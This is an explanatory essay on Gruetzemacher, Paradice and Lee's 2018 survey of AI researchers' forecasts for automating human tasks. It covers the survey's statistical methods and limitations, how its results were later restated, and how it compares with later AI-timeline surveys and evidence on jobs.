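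None of the 55 papers used a transformer. One cited BERT, then the most popular transformer model, but only as an idea for future work. Four cited the best-known earlier methods for turning words into numbers with neural networks. The most common technique was sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text such as a product review is favorable or unfavorable. Gruetzemacher and Paradice concluded that much of the field was using methods that were no longer the best available. In an appendix, they suggested how newer models might have helped with each paper.

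The finding is sound but a little unfair to the field. BERT came out in late 2018, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice ran their search in September 2020. Papers in top business journals often take several years to go from first analysis to publication, so many of the 55 research teams had chosen their methods before BERT existed. The review also left out *Decision Support Systems* and the main IS conference, where more of the text-mining work appeared and new methods might have shown up sooner.

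Gruetzemacher and Paradice saw no apparent reason to expect progress in AI to slow. They pointed to SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which people scored 89.8. BERT scored 69.0 when the test came out in 2019. An improved version of BERT reached 84.6 within three months, and Google's T5 reached 88.9 less than three months after that. Several models had passed the human score by the time the review appeared, although some observers had predicted that the last few points would be by far the hardest. Gruetzemacher and Paradice also cited OpenAI research suggesting that models would keep improving as developers used more data and computing power.

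Five years later, the expectation has proved right, but the review's practical advice has become dated. A researcher in 2026 can usually describe the categories to a general-purpose model in plain English and have it sort the complaints without any fine-tuning. Gruetzemacher and Paradice had partly foreseen this. They noted that GPT-3 could do some tasks after seeing only a few examples, and they expected such abilities to reduce the skill users would need.

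### Paradice's own views on AI

We have no statement by Paradice alone about the risks of modern AI or how governments should regulate it. When he spoke to the college in 2015 and 2020, he talked about analytics, education and the systems people had come to rely on during the pandemic. The nearest thing to a prediction under his name is the opening of the language-model review, where he and Gruetzemacher wrote that these models might transform business and society beyond what most people foresaw. We can't tell how strongly each of them believed it.

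The papers Gruetzemacher wrote with Paradice don't reflect his concern about AI risk. The mapping papers are mainly about how to help researchers build human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that they saw "little downside" in a map. Someone worried about the dangers of such AI would see an obvious downside, because a good map might help people build it before anyone knew how to make it safe.

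## The 2018 survey of AI researchers

The two mapping papers were about how AI might reach human level. To study when it might, Gruetzemacher and Paradice ran a survey with Kang Bok Lee, an assistant professor of business analytics. In the summer of 2018 they collected 406 email addresses at three conferences: ICML, a leading meeting on machine learning; IJCAI, a general AI conference; and the HLAI conference in Prague. They received 164 complete responses. Seven came from people they did not count as experts, such as journalists and human resources staff, so they analyzed the other 157.

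Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee released the results as a preprint in 2019. The journal version appeared in 2020 with a new title, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, and a new emphasis on work.

According to the preprint, 119 of the 286 people from ICML and IJCAI completed the survey, as did 45 of the 120 from HLAI. These counts give completion rates of 41.6% and 37.5%, which do not match the rates printed beside them, but the error doesn't affect the forecasts.

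### Tasks instead of "general intelligence"

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked what share of human tasks AI could do, a quantity that could in principle be counted, and avoided terms such as "general intelligence". One researcher may take that term to mean a capable office assistant and another a machine that outthinks all of humanity, so two people who expect the same progress can give dates decades apart.

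They also thought that people who build specialised systems could forecast this kind of progress without imagining anything exotic, such as AI that improves itself or a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They wanted forecasts for the earlier stages because AI that had already changed society might speed up or disrupt whatever came next.

According to Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), which reproduces the survey's wording, respondents estimated when AI systems would collectively do 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical human, and were instructed to "Think feasibility." Human tasks meant all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. The survey distinguished tasks from jobs, since AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

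The survey covered five scenarios. In three, many narrow systems together could do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. In the other two, a single broadly capable system could do 90% or 99%. A hospital with separate programs for reading scans, planning rotas and billing is partway towards the first kind. The second kind is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI.

### From three answers to a curve

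For each scenario, respondents gave three numbers: the years until they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it. Survey researchers usually turn such answers into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. The chance that the event happens within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t u^{k-1} e^{-u/\theta}\,du,$$

where $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer tries values of $k$ and $\theta$ until the curve passes as close as possible to the three answers.

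For narrow systems doing 90% of tasks, the median answers were 10 years for a 10% chance, 25 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and scale 11.2 years fits these answers well, reaching the same probabilities after about 9, 24 and 52 years. We can also use it to estimate the chance for years the survey didn't cover. For 2026, eight years after the survey, it gives about 8%.

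A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks the event may never happen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pointed out this flaw in the method in *Forecasting AI Progress*, their report on a similar survey from 2019. That report is a different work from Gruetzemacher's research agenda, which has the same main title.

The next step is to combine many people's curves. The common method is to average their probabilities for each year, but a few extreme answers can move an average a long way. If three experts put the chance by 2040 at 20%, 30% and 90%, the average is about 47%, although two of the three are far below that. Median aggregation takes the middle value for each year, which here is 30%. The combined curve then reaches 50% in the median of the years in which the experts' own curves reach 50%.

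Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that taking the median of experts' distributions gives better-calibrated results than averaging them when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and are impressed by the same demos, so they are hardly independent, and nobody knows how well calibrated they are over 25 years. The median is still a sensible choice, mainly because it limits the influence of outliers.

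### What the respondents expected

The median respondent thought AI could do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected this to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered the whole range of possibilities. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee wrote that the figures therefore had minimal value as quantitative forecasts, but they thought the general upward shift was informative.

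The median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI doing 90% of human tasks within 25 years, or by 2043, and a 50% chance of it doing 99% within 50 years, or by 2068. The less demanding narrow scenarios had the earliest dates and the narrowest ranges. Going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, presumably because the remaining tasks would be those that had resisted all earlier attempts.

One median changed between the preprint and the journal abstract. In the abstract, Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the median for a 10% chance of 99% automation at 15 years. In the preprint it is 25 or 30 years, depending on whether the question was about narrow systems or a broadly capable one, and 15 years is the median for a broadly capable system doing 90%. The other medians in the abstract did not change, except that 21.5% was rounded to 22%. A reanalysis of the data would probably have changed more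 of the figures, so the most likely explanation is that someone attached the 15 to the wrong scenario. It is safer not to quote the 15-year figure for 99% automation.

The survey also covered computing power. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had reported that the computation used for major AI results was doubling about every three and a half months. Respondents gave the trend a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten years. Taken literally, this was a terrible forecast, because ten years of such doubling would multiply the computation by about 20 billion. Even if computing became ten times cheaper, a training run that cost a million dollars in 2018 would cost about two quadrillion in 2028, many times the world's annual economic output. Most respondents probably meant only that developers would keep using much more computing power, and they have done so.

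About half of them (51.2%) also thought that AI research would go at least twice as fast if every researcher had unlimited computing power.

### The difference between the conferences

The clearest statistical result is that HLAI conference attendees expected everything sooner. The researchers estimated how forecasts varied with conference, role, region and gender. They used the logarithm of the forecast, so each coefficient corresponds to a percentage difference. For a single system doing 99% of tasks, the coefficient for HLAI was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, HLAI attendees' forecasts were $e^{-0.774} \approx 0.46$ times as long as those of otherwise similar people, or about 54% shorter.

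The preprint does not specify the type of logarithm, but the reported medians fit natural logarithms better than base-10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in the journal highlights that HLAI attendees gave a median forecast of 15 years for 90% of tasks. With natural logarithms, the coefficient for narrow systems doing 90% of tasks implies about 30 years for everyone else, which fits the overall median of 25 years. Base-10 logarithms would imply about 70 years, which is too long to fit that median.

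| Scenario | HLAI forecasts shorter by | HLAI ranges narrower by |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 31% | 41% |
| Narrow systems, 90% | 49% | 57% |
| Broadly capable system, 90% | 50% | 51% |
| Narrow systems, 99% | 46% | 46% |
| Broadly capable system, 99% | 54% | 53% |

The range in the last column is the gap between a person's 10% and 90% dates. HLAI attendees had narrower ranges, so they were more confident as well as more optimistic, though some narrowing is expected when all three dates are earlier.

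This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of the ten HLAI coefficients pass the usual 5% threshold, and the tenth, for the median in the easiest scenario, just misses it. Of the 90 coefficients for the other nine variables, four pass. Chance alone would produce four or five, so these data provide no good evidence that region, role or gender mattered. The sample included only seven women.

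Even with the conference included, the model explains only about 6% to 16% of the variation between people. Most of the disagreement was among researchers who had gone to the same kind of conference and did similar work.

The survey included four calibration questions about the near future, which could help show whether the HLAI attendees' confidence was justified. Not all of the questions could be scored when the preprint came out, so the researchers tried a shortcut they called "naïve calibration". They assumed that nobody should be certain about the future, and identified the 41 of 157 respondents who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one calibration question.

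This test is crude, because someone who writes 0% when they mean 0.3% has made only a small mistake. The two groups' ranges for the hardest scenario differed in width by a factor of about 1.8, but their median dates hardly differed, and HLAI attendees' forecasts were still about 52% shorter after the model accounted for the test. In four of the five scenarios, the model for the median date explained less of the variation after the researchers added the new variable. That cannot happen with ordinary regressions on the same data, so they must have used an adjusted measure or a slightly different sample. The researchers called the results inconclusive, which seems right.

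### Reasons to discount the dates

Most people at a conference on human-level AI already think the subject is worth their time. They made up 27% of the respondents, far more than their share of the field. Without them, the median for 90% of tasks would have been closer to 30 years than 25. The ICML and IJCAI attendees may have selected themselves too, since people who find such questions silly are less likely to give an email address. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing to every author at two major conferences and comparing those who replied with those who didn't. They found no worrying differences in the characteristics they could measure.

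The form of the question also affects the answers. The 2018 respondents all named years for fixed probabilities. Half of those in the 2019 survey instead gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median date was 2070, compared with 2050 for the rest. Logically, both forms should produce the same date, so the 20-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast before they were asked.

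It is also unclear what "90% of human tasks" means. "Reassure a nervous patient" could be one task or several, and it may or may not count as much as "drive a truck", which occupies far more people. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes similar trouble in studies where experts rated AI on tasks from real occupations. Those experts were given particular tasks and still found the descriptions ambiguous and wanted more context, while the 2018 respondents had to imagine the whole list. Zhang and colleagues later tied their definition to O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, which makes it a little clearer.

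The journal title claims more than the answers can support. Respondents estimated what AI would be able to do, and in the preprint the researchers wrote that the study was not designed to support conclusions about economic effects. By 2020 they were describing the same answers as forecasts of "labor displacement". A hospital with software that can read scans may still employ a radiologist because the law requires one, patients want one, or someone has to handle unusual cases.

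### How 50 years became "human-level AI by 2068"

Most readers encountered the survey through a chart in an Our World in Data article, which plotted individual answers from the 2018 survey beside those from two others. Our World in Data used the question about narrow systems doing 99% of tasks as the closest match for human-level AI, a choice the article explains in an appendix. The World Economic Forum then republished the article for a much wider audience as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023).

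Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shortened the description further in a post about a 2022 forecasting tournament. They listed the survey as giving a 50% chance of approximately "HLMI" by 2068, which they defined as human-level machine intelligence. The respondents had not used that term, and their answer was about many narrow systems taken together.

The choice of question also makes the 2018 respondents look more cautious than they were. The 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human, and its combined date was 2060. The 2018 date of 2068 is later than that, but the closest 2018 question, about 90% of tasks, gives 2043. The fairest comparison is with the half of the 2019 sample who answered in the same form, and they said 2050. Leaving out the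 HLAI attendees moves the 2018 date to about 2048, so the two surveys agree rather well when similar people answer similar questions.

### Later surveys

Researchers have since become much more optimistic about AI's abilities, though unevenly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The respondents' combined forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Yet those who were asked when all jobs would be automated gave 2116. It is hard to see which jobs would be left if machines could do every task, so the gap of almost 70 years is another reason not to take any single date very seriously.

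The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Including the 20% chance that the panel would not agree by 2100, the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The definition set a high bar by requiring AI to outperform very good professionals, but it was easier to meet because it excluded physical work.

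| Survey | What AI can do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of human tasks, many systems together | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of human tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, many systems together | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every job, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
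| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

People who seek out the subject still give earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2033 in February 2026, for a definition that includes some robotics. The HLAI attendees chose the same year in 2018 for 90% of tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an earlier median, 2030, for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, from a group that forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the group's 421 members as fairly junior and recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were still about right on AI test scores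 and too low on revenue, so the views of such people deserve to be taken seriously.

### The forecasts eight years later

The 2018 respondents expected AI to be able to do 40% of human tasks by 2023 and 60% by 2028, which implies a little over half by late 2026. Nobody has counted the tasks to check this. For work at a computer, half now looks like an underestimate. In May 2026 the evaluator METR found that an Anthropic model, Mythos, could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert had just predicted that this figure would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Robots are well behind, and much of the physical work of cleaners, plumbers and nurses is still beyond them. Whether the overall figure has passed 50% depends on how finely one divides each kind of work into tasks.

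The forecast of a 10% chance that AI would do 90% of human tasks by 2028 has not come true so far, but with odds that low, a miss would be very weak evidence against the forecast. The 50% dates are further off. AI has improved faster than most researchers expected. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could arguably do so within a year. This favors the HLAI attendees' forecasts over the majority's, at least for non-physical work. The four calibration questions would be a fairer test of individual respondents, but the journal abstract and highlights don't include the scores.

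Work itself has changed much less. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026) estimates that 20% of American employment is at least half automated, but that only 5.1% is also free of nontechnical barriers to replacing the worker, such as clients who prefer a person. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on jobs and finds it mixed. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but could not link it to whether firms had adopted AI.

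Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff and other experts to suppose that AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario close to the more extreme ones from 2018. Even in that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of that fall to AI.
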